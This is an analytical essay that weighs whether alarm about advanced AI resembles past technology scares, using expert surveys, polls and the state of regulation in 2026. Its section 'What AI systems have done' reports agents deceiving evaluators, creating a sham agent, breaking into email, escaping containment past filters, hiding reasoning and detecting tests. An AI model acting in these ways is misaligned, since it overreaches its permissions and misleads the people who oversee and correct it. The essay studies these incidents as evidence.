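In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and other researchers worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

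In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding rules for the recombinant DNA research it funded. To test the fear that such research could create dangerous microbes, scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria. They found in 1979 that it was far less infectious there than as an ordinary virus. The institutes began relaxing the rules that year. Within a few years most experiments were exempt, and no outbreak followed.

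The alarm about recombinant DNA that led to the 1975 Asilomar conference was probably false, though people still disagree about whether the scientists overreacted. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter that called for a pause on some experiments. The feared epidemic never came, even after the rules were relaxed. That is better evidence of a false alarm than the lack of serious Y2K failures, because nearly every important computer system had been repaired before 2000. But the scientists' response probably wasn't a panic, since there was little evidence in 1974 that the experiments were either safe or dangerous, and most of the delayed experiments went ahead within a year.

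### Choosing the reference class

How often alarms about technology appear to have been false depends largely on the reference class, the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one. The Pessimists Archive collects alarms over inventions that turned out well. *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed*, by Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, gives a similar impression from economic history, but it covers anxiety about technological change and the economy, not about poisons or explosions.

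*Warnings*, a 2017 book by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, tells of experts who foresaw disasters and were ignored. The NDU Press review (2017) lists reasons Clarke and Eddy give for such failures, including the expert's off-putting personality, and finds their faith in an analyst's personal judgement a little quaint. Bayesian Investor (2018) thinks they chose their cases well but never explained how they chose them. Because the book leaves out ignored experts who were wrong, a reader who knows only these stories would conclude that ignored experts are usually right.

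Whether an alarm proved false can depend on who is judging. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 argues that many moral warnings came true by the standards of the people who made them. Opponents of easier divorce said that more marriages would end, and more did, but later generations minded less. This matters for alarms about novels or radio, where the dispute is partly over values. It doesn't apply to the alarm about asbestos, because people still consider mesothelioma harmful.

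Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence, shows how much the choice can change a conclusion. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the arguments for a new alarm have survived several years of expert criticism, and that arguments for true alarms do so three times as often as arguments for false ones, a "likelihood ratio" of 3.

| Reference class | Share of true alarms in it | Chance that the new alarm is true |
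|---|---|---|
| Newspaper scares about consumer inventions | 5% | 14% |
| Half weight on each of the two classes | 27.5% | 53% |
| Scientists' warnings of physical harm | 50% | 75% |

The same evidence triples the odds in both cases. For the newspaper scares, the odds rise from 5:95 to 15:95, a chance of about 14 percent. For the scientists' warnings, they rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a chance of 75 percent, which is more than five times as high. Someone who started with the odds for the newspaper scares would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 57 to reach 75 percent.

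A reader on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten asks that people who argue by analogy at least use close analogies. This is good advice, but following it risks counting the same fact twice. If someone groups an alarm with scientists' warnings because scientists are giving it, they cannot then count the scientists' support as further evidence.

What counts as a true alarm also differs between reference classes. Mazur's 18 valid warnings were about real threats to health, none of which could have ended civilisation, so his 58 percent is little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. And a reference class gives only the probability in the formula for unequal errors, so even a low figure doesn't settle whether to act, which also depends on how harmful each error would be.

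### Warnings that nobody could have recorded as true

The record of past alarms about human extinction is bound to look reassuring, because nobody would have survived to record a true one. Suppose people had given ten separate warnings of extinction over the past century, and the danger each time was 10 percent. Humanity would have had a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving all ten. If the danger had been 1 percent each time, the chance would have been 90 percent. In either case, any survivors would have counted ten false alarms.

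In 2010, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom coined the term "anthropic shadow" for the way this effect hides past dangers from the people who survived them. Survival is still some evidence of safety, though much weaker evidence than "ten out of ten" suggests. Some take the anthropic shadow to mean that survival is no evidence of safety, but the philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests otherwise. A prisoner who survives when fifty marksmen fire could not have observed any other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, someone who initially thought the two levels of danger equally likely should now put about 72 percent on the lower one (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.35)).

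Forecasting contests have a related problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* cautions that forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people earn points for accurate predictions, can safely predict survival because "points won't matter if everybody dies".

Near misses are better evidence about the risk of nuclear war than the fact that no such war has happened, because people survive near misses and can record them. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was malfunctioning. The fact that only survivors can record history does not excuse failed predictions of smaller disasters, such as a famine in the 1970s, which many people would have survived.

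### The missing dataset

In the 2020s, people worried about AI began asking for a proper dataset of past claims that a new technology would lead to catastrophe. They wanted it to record whether the people building the technology shared the fear, and whether the argument would have withstood scrutiny at the time. One proposal put the cost at no more than $20,000. None appears to have been published by December 2026.

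The nearest substitutes for a full record of alarms about technology leave out cases needed to work out how often alarms were false. *BLIP* (2024) is a tool for exploring the undesirable consequences of digital technologies, so it covers harms whether or not anyone warned of them and omits warnings that came to nothing. AI Impacts lists events that galvanised public concern about a technology, which leaves out alarms that few people noticed.

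To build a useful dataset, researchers would have to choose cases without regard to how they turned out. Luu, a blogger who checked old predictions about the future, did this by taking the forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists instead of picking memorable successes or failures. Mazur had a similar advantage because he used a list that Lawless drew up in the 1970s, before anyone knew how many of the warnings would prove true. Researchers could start with the 200 or so episodes that Lawless's team first collected, and add warnings that appeared in scientific journals in the same years but never reached the newspapers.

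## How AI warnings compare with those about reactors and crops

There is no full record of past alarms, so people who compare AI with reactors and GM crops have to show that the cases are alike in the ways that matter. The cases are least alike in what specialists think.

| | Nuclear reactors | GM crops | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Residents, campaigners and a minority of scientists | Campaigners, organic farmers and a few scientists | Campaigners, but also founders of the field and staff at leading companies |
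| What specialists thought | Most were much calmer than the public | Most were much calmer than the public | Most are more hopeful than the public, but many see a real chance of catastrophe |
| Evidence at the time | Known physics, but little experience of large reactors | Laboratory and field tests, then years of people eating the food | Experiments and security incidents, but no catastrophe |
| Worst feared harm | Thousands of deaths and a contaminated region | Widespread illness and damage to wildlife | Human extinction or loss of control |
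| How reversible | Reactors can close, but land may stay contaminated for decades | Farmers can stop planting, but genes may spread to other plants | Permanent, if it happened |
| Who gained from delay | Coal, oil and gas companies | Sellers of insecticide and organic food | Companies trying to catch up, or the leader if a slowdown froze its lead |
| The alternative | Mostly coal | Ordinary crops, often with more insecticide | Existing AI and human work |

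The harm from delay was probably more obvious with reactors than it is with AI. Utilities without reactors burned coal, which kills people every year in numbers that economists can estimate. If more advanced AI were delayed, people would keep using the AI they have and miss whatever medicines and wealth the more advanced AI might have brought. That loss could be enormous, as Bostrom argues, but nobody can measure it yet.

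The permanence of an AI catastrophe would make it worse, but not more likely. Most people have to rely on specialists to judge how likely it is.

### Hopeful experts and the chance of catastrophe

Students and members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty hazards, while fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth on the same list. American scientists were also far more likely than the public to call GM food safe.

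Opinion about AI in general looks similar at first. For the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. They drew the experts from the programmes of 21 conferences.

| Share who say that | AI experts | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
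| They are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| They are more concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| They are highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| They worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |

The experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public, but just as keen on regulation. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts in private business.

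In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey that included questions about human extinction. Of these, 2,778, or 15 percent, took part. One version of the question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Across three versions of the question, between 41 and 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more.

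Critics have questioned how many researchers answered this survey, and which ones. The Daily Beast complained that only about 150 people had answered the extinction question in the 2022 round. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers gave each version of the question to a random share of the respondents, so the others had not skipped it. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought they took the existential threat for granted. If many unworried researchers did the same, the median would be too high. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end. Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent.

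That defends the sample well, but the number itself is still unreliable. Researchers who considered only extinction caused by people's inability to control AI gave a median of 10 percent, twice the figure for extinction caused by AI in any way, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely. Ordinary people are even more sensitive to wording. When Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in 2023, the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they put the question, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events.

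In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take the survey in the summer of 2024, and used 4,260 of the replies. Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent, ahead of misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. About 87 percent thought the benefits of AI at least matched the risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in an earlier survey.

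(The two teams even disagree about the response rate to this survey. O’Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started, while AI Impacts says 4 percent, which counts only the replies that the researchers used.)

Critics of AI warnings can fairly cite the 3 percent against anyone who says researchers think of little but extinction, but it does not contradict the 5 percent median. A researcher can think extinction has a 5 percent chance of happening and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Another 4 percent named the control or "alignment" of AI, meaning whether it pursues the goals people intended. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which discusses the same survey, accepts that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story".

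Both surveys are more than two years old, which is a long time in AI. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. On this question the public was less worried than the specialists, the reverse of what happened with reactors and GM food.

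An event of that size would be closer in scale to a plane crash than to the end of civilisation. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, if AI progress is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. People with good forecasting records may give lower estimates of the very worst outcomes. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 percent, and experts on the various dangers put it at 6 percent. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, so it is unclear how well their skill carries over to longer forecasts.

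### Warnings from the people who built it

Nuclear industry insiders gave warnings too. In February 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric to campaign against reactors. They were experienced managers, but they had not invented the technology.

Paul Christiano helped invent the method that made chatbots usable, training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He used to expect AI to advance gradually and people to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In November 2026, by then on the board of OpenAI's foundation, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue goals of their own, and that a president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American army (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).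 Christiano thinks many people would probably die. He puts the risk of a takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, spoke at the same event. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton spent his career assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

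Later that month, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a similar mood inside the companies. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models were safe to release. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

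Complaints from two dozen anonymous sources do not show what share of the staff agree with them. But the marketing argument explains these complaints less well than it explains a chief executive's speech, because several of the employees feared that their bosses would put profit before safety, and saying so is unlikely to help promote the company.

Prominent experts still disagree widely about the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from less than 0.01 percent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 percent. Christiano's is 46 percent, so he was an optimist only by comparison. They do not all mean the same thing by "doom", but that can hardly account for such a wide range.

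### Whether experts can share a mistake

Sceptics reply that specialists can be wrong together. People who work on AI read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues, and many chose the field because they expected it to change the world. Developing a technology does not make someone reliable at predicting its effects. The biologists behind the Asilomar conference knew more about recombinant DNA than anyone else, but the epidemic they feared never came. The physicists who warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that a chain reaction could be used to make a bomb, though, were right.

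A shared outlook can also hide a danger. Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Canada's parliament that he entered the field hoping to learn that experts had good reasons not to fear extinction. He found that almost nobody was thinking about it. For most of his time in the field the subject was taboo, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. The earlier calm among AI researchers was therefore poor evidence of safety. Now that famous people have broken the taboo, some of their juniors may be expressing concern because it is fashionable, and a survey can't easily separate them from those who have thought it through.

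The sceptics' reply is stronger against AI forecasts than it would have been against scientists' views on GM food, because those scientists could draw on feeding studies and years of people eating the crops. An AI researcher who gives a 5 percent chance of extinction is guessing about machines that do not exist yet. Knowing how to build today's systems helps with such guesses, but nobody has been able to test them against results, whether they are LeCun's or Yampolskiy's.

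Outsiders can check experts' reasoning even when they can't do the science. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, handled recombinant DNA research after the federal rules came out in 1976. The mayor did not want to leave the matter to Harvard and MIT, so a local board heard evidence twice a week throughout the autumn. In February 1977 the city let the research go ahead but required regular inspections and a biohazards committee, which went beyond the federal rules. Even with this scrutiny, Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

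### What AI systems have done

Much of the argument about loss of control was hypothetical when Carlsmith set it out in 2022. By late 2026, people had seen AI systems do some of what it describes, on a small scale.

In his Toronto lecture, Christiano described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Field, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude tried to complete a challenge by posting malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. A maintainer of the code stood in its way. The agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

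On 20 September 2026 a research model escaped from a restricted training environment at OpenAI. It bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the model had found a gap in the filtering and that an automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

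This was OpenAI's second pause in two months. The first followed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, as ABC News reported in August in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after that attack had proved insufficient.

Researchers also find it harder to tell what a model is doing. They used to rely on the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they act, but Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a misleading "cover story". Christiano explains in Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, that models can also detect tests and adjust their behaviour to what the tester seems to want. Good behaviour in a test is therefore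 less reassuring.

The way developers train these models probably explains much of this. In reinforcement learning, they reward a model for passing tests, even if it passes by cheating. The Claude agent may have lied simply because lying helped it finish the task. That would fit the theory of instrumental convergence, since the lie served another goal.

None of the systems in these incidents held out for long against people determined to stop them, and nobody has shown that the agents had long-term aims of their own. The incidents are evidence for the early steps of the argument about loss of control, but much weaker evidence for the last step, in which the loss becomes permanent. The escape at OpenAI is stronger evidence than most of the experiments that Uuk and colleagues reviewed, because nobody staged it. But accidents like these would probably happen even if people eventually learned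 to control advanced AI, so they should raise estimates of the probability of catastrophe only moderately. The incidents are strong evidence that the companies' containment was unreliable in 2026.

### The five criteria applied to AI

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic give a mixed result.

| Criterion | AI by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Half of Americans are more concerned than excited | Met |
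| Hostility | Some people attack AI companies and data centres, but there is no agreed folk devil | Partly met |
| Consensus | Most people want more regulation, but they disagree about catastrophe | Not met for catastrophe |
| Disproportion | Experts' estimates run from almost zero to near certainty | Too early to judge for the alarm as a whole |
| Volatility | Concern has risen and stayed high | Not met so far |

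The figure for concern comes from Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. The figure was 37 percent in 2021, according to Aigazine. These polls don't measure fear of extinction, since people who say they are concerned about AI may be thinking of their jobs or their children's schoolwork.

A panic should flare up and die down quickly. Concern about AI seems to have held steady, at 51 percent in August 2024 and 50 percent the following June. The argument over extinction is older. Eden (2016) complained in *The Singularity Controversy* that an American think tank had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Alarm that lasts ten years resembles the disputes over reactors and GM crops more than the one over the Mods and Rockers. The alarm could still collapse, which would change this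 verdict.

Disproportion matters most, and whether alarm about AI is disproportionate depends on whose alarm it is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few percent and wants precautions is in the middle of expert opinion. Someone who is sure that everyone will die, or that there is no danger, is far outside it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard University gave a median estimate of around 50 percent before it began, ten times the median among researchers in 2023. The attendees had chosen to be there, they were asked a slightly different question, and AI had advanced since 2023. Still, the gap suggests that some people are more alarmed than most specialists, as some were about reactors, though it doesn't show that the specialists' own concern is a panic.

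### Three Mile Island as a model for an AI accident

Some people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", an accident that frightens the public into demanding safety rules without doing irreparable harm. Their model is often Three Mile Island. Some experts questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

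The accident did change opinion quickly, although it released little radiation. An explosion at an army test reactor in Idaho had killed three men in 1961 and drawn far less attention, so the accident's size cannot explain the reaction. By 1979 people had been arguing about reactors for years, and many had just seen *The China Syndrome*. The accident took up 40 percent of the evening television news in its first week. The company's spokesmen made matters worse by giving assurances they soon had to withdraw.

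Similar conditions exist for AI. Films have shown machines turning on their makers, and 62 percent of the American adults surveyed by McClain and colleagues had little confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. The escape at OpenAI also resembles the accident at Three Mile Island, which the lessons of a similar failure in Ohio in 1977 had not reached in any useful form. OpenAI did try to learn from the attack on Hugging Face, but its agents got out again within weeks of the first pause.

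In other ways the model fits badly. Everyone knew which machine had failed at Three Mile Island and where it was. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that an AI trying to undermine human control could turn people against one another, leaving the public unsure whether to blame the AI, the company or a government misusing it. People already argue about whether to blame OpenAI or its software for the attack on Hugging Face.

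The economic conditions for AI are also nearly the opposite of those for nuclear power. American utilities already had more capacity than they could use, so they gave up little by cancelling plants. AI companies are racing to build, and their customers want more. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until October 1985, while OpenAI resumed training after eleven days, though its incident alarmed the public much less because nobody had to consider evacuating.

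In Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Hinton expects an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl. A disaster on that scale would probably frighten people into action, at least for a time. But Ukrainians accepted reactors again within a few years of Chernobyl because they were short of electricity, and businesses and armies that depend on AI may be just as reluctant to give it up.

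## What worry about AI has changed so far

No AI accident has yet forced people to choose between safety and a technology they need, but by September 2026 many Americans were telling pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. Two of the three tests for a harmful panic are whether the alarm changed policy or use, and whether that change did more harm than good.

### How many Americans fear extinction

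The 63 percent that Hammer quoted comes from a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, which the firm Public First ran online from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk, and 26 percent, the largest of the three groups, chose the mildest answer, a moderate risk. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that only 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. The poll took place days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage.

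Other pollsters asked different questions and got very different answers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recorded the most worry, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* recorded the least. The question in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* didn't mention AI.

| Poll | What it asked about | Answer |
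|---|---|---|
| Jain, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% said moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% were very or somewhat concerned |

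Some of the gap between June and September may be a real change in opinion, since the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation happened in between. But wording must explain much of it, because people can say they are "somewhat concerned" without holding a strong view. Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll ranked AI among their two most important issues, so nearly everyone who expected extinction cared more about something else, which would be strange if they firmly believed it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent were more worried about AI agents acting by themselves.

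Support for stopping AI depends on the wording too. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31 percent wanted them to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down. Milder measures are popular almost everywhere. In the same poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans, think AI is developing too quickly.

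### A technology people choose to use

More than a billion people now use AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 59 percent of 1,320 American adults surveyed in June and July 2026 had used AI at least a few times in the past month, including 34 percent who had used it many times or almost every day. Another 21 percent had not used it at all.

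Reactors and GM crops never had users in this sense. Someone who switches on a lamp cannot tell whether the electricity came from uranium or coal, and most Americans ate GM soya without knowing it. If either technology disappeared, shoppers and householders would hardly notice, unless prices rose. People who ask a chatbot for help every morning know what they would lose. (They do not choose all of it, of course, since employers and search engines also put AI in front of people who never asked for it.)

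Worry about AI does not seem to have reduced its use. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared its March results with those of April 2025. The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. Some people who distrust AI evidently use it anyway, though use might have grown even faster without the worry.

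Grady and Castro would expect people to worry less about AI as they use it, and the Annenberg survey gives them some support. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, party, education and income. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, and between 2025 and 2026 opinion of AI worsened while use spread. By contrast, Barrab's *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* reports that 56 percent of voters polled in July 2026 had a favourable view, though people can like AI as a product and still want someone to control it.

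### The worries behind the new rules

Fear of catastrophe has had less influence on policy than on opinion. The measures that already restrict AI companies or users came mainly from other worries.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main worry behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Halts on data centres | In force in hundreds of places | Electricity bills, water and noise |
| School bans in New York City and Los Angeles | Announced in September | Children |
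| US government access to new models | Formally voluntary | National security |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not passed | Loss of control |
| Britain's "Manchester Compact" | Not agreed | Loss of control |

Worry about jobs is as widespread as worry about control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults want the government to make each issue a priority. Yet jobs are not the main reason for any of these five measures.

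### Data centres and electricity bills

By October 2026 nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centres, according to *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (Scripps News, 2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that most states had at least one such place by August. Most of the measures are temporary and meant to give officials time to write rules. In November, for example, the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted unanimously to extend its pause through June 2027. Voters decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026 and favoured tighter controls in 46 of them, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

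States have also moved to restrict data centres. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an order blocking new large ones for up to a year, and Texas has paused permits for them. Blackridge Research's *How Data Center Moratoriums Are Reshaping Global Site Selection* reports that Maine's legislature approved a halt, but the governor vetoed it. Luccioni and LaCroix add that Thailand has temporarily stopped construction nationwide.

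Hochul justified her order by saying that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). She also mentioned water and noise. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72 percent of those who opposed a local data centre cited electricity costs, 64 percent water and 41 percent noise. But the pollsters offered only those three reasons, so the poll could not have detected opposition based on fear of AI.

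Hammer treats the backlash as part of the panic. He points out that Americans were about evenly divided over data centres in December 2025, and he attributes the change in mood to executives such as Amodei who warned of catastrophe. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* does show an even split, with 36 percent supporting a local data centre, 32 percent opposing it and 32 percent unsure. But opposition to data centres rose before Amodei's September warning. In Annenberg's surveys, it went from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July, while opinion about AI itself barely changed.

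Annenberg's figures for users also count against Hammer's explanation. Heavy users of AI were much more hopeful about it than people who never used it, but 60 percent of heavy users opposed a local data centre, compared with 64 percent of non-users. If fear of AI were causing the opposition, the two groups should have differed more. Dislike of the companies may still play a part, since 74 percent of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

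### Schools, security and superintelligence

In September 2026 New York City announced a ban on generative AI for pupils in its elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its pupils, according to Education Week. Fear of catastrophe is an unlikely reason for either decision, because keeping chatbots away from pupils would not stop an AI from escaping its developers.

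The federal government has interfered more directly with the most advanced models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but expressly avoided requiring licences. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice, despite the order. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

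National security was probably the main reason for the export controls, since governments use them mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Fear of extinction almost certainly was not. Three months later President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax", a remark Hammer praises, and he opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. His administration has nevertheless imposed one of the toughest restrictions any government has placed on an advanced model. Worries about national security and extinction overlap, since a model that can attack foreign computer networks would also be more dangerous if it escaped.

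Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, clearly motivated by fear of losing control of AI. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise systems already in use. In November, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which might be easier to pass.

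The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants governments to act before AI can improve itself without human direction. On 30 November 2026 he said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial use. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so the proposal may delay binding rules in Britain.

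OpenAI's two pauses are a more concrete result of concern about control. But the company was responding to its own security incidents and would probably have had to act even if the public had been calm.

### Slowing what people do not yet depend on

Societies find it easier to stop a technology before they depend on it. European governments blocked GM crops that their farmers hardly grew, but allowed imports of the GM soya that those farmers fed to their animals. American utilities cancelled reactors that nobody relied on yet, but kept most of their operating reactors running. Countries still burn coal and oil, which do far more harm than GM crops or nuclear power, because replacing them is slow and expensive.

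By this argument, governments could stop work on more powerful AI with fairly little disruption, because people would keep the chatbots they have and no hospital or bank yet relies on a superintelligence. The respondents who told Politico's pollsters that AI was already "good enough" were in effect making this argument. It applies to each new generation of models, because today's users do not yet depend on the next one.

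Governments sometimes withdraw a technology that people depend on. After the Fukushima accident, Germany and Japan shut down reactors that were supplying electricity. A frightening enough accident could lead a government to withdraw AI that people use every day, at least for a while.

But the companies and their investors already depend on models that do not exist yet. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Much of that money would be wasted if development stopped. Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections to support light regulation and candidates friendly to the industry.

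Rivalry with China makes it even harder to halt AI development. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that people in the Politico poll were split over whether to slow development if America might then fall behind. The closest precedent is nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power. The superpowers kept building nuclear weapons for decades despite large protests, because each feared the other, and they made deep cuts only when relations improved.

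AI could still be slowed, though probably not in the way reactors were. Opponents of reactors raised costs and caused delays when demand was weak, and the combination often ended projects. While demand for AI is strong, a company that faces local opposition can build in the next county. If investors lost confidence, the same opposition might stop many more projects. A national government can act without waiting for investors to lose confidence. The Commerce Department got two models withdrawn almost at once, whereas the American nuclear industry took about a decade to decline.

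### What the restrictions have cost

The firm SemiAnalysis checked planned data centre projects one by one to try to measure what halts on them had achieved. Tom's Hardware published the results in October 2026 in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Projects in places with halts had a planned capacity of about 21 gigawatts, but only three, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. Most halts either did not cover the actual site, did not affect the permit or did not conflict with the construction timetable.

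SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. If that happened at a steady rate, the 2.3 gigawatts of delayed capacity would equal about 22 days of building. The true effect could be larger, because the audit left out the pause in Texas.

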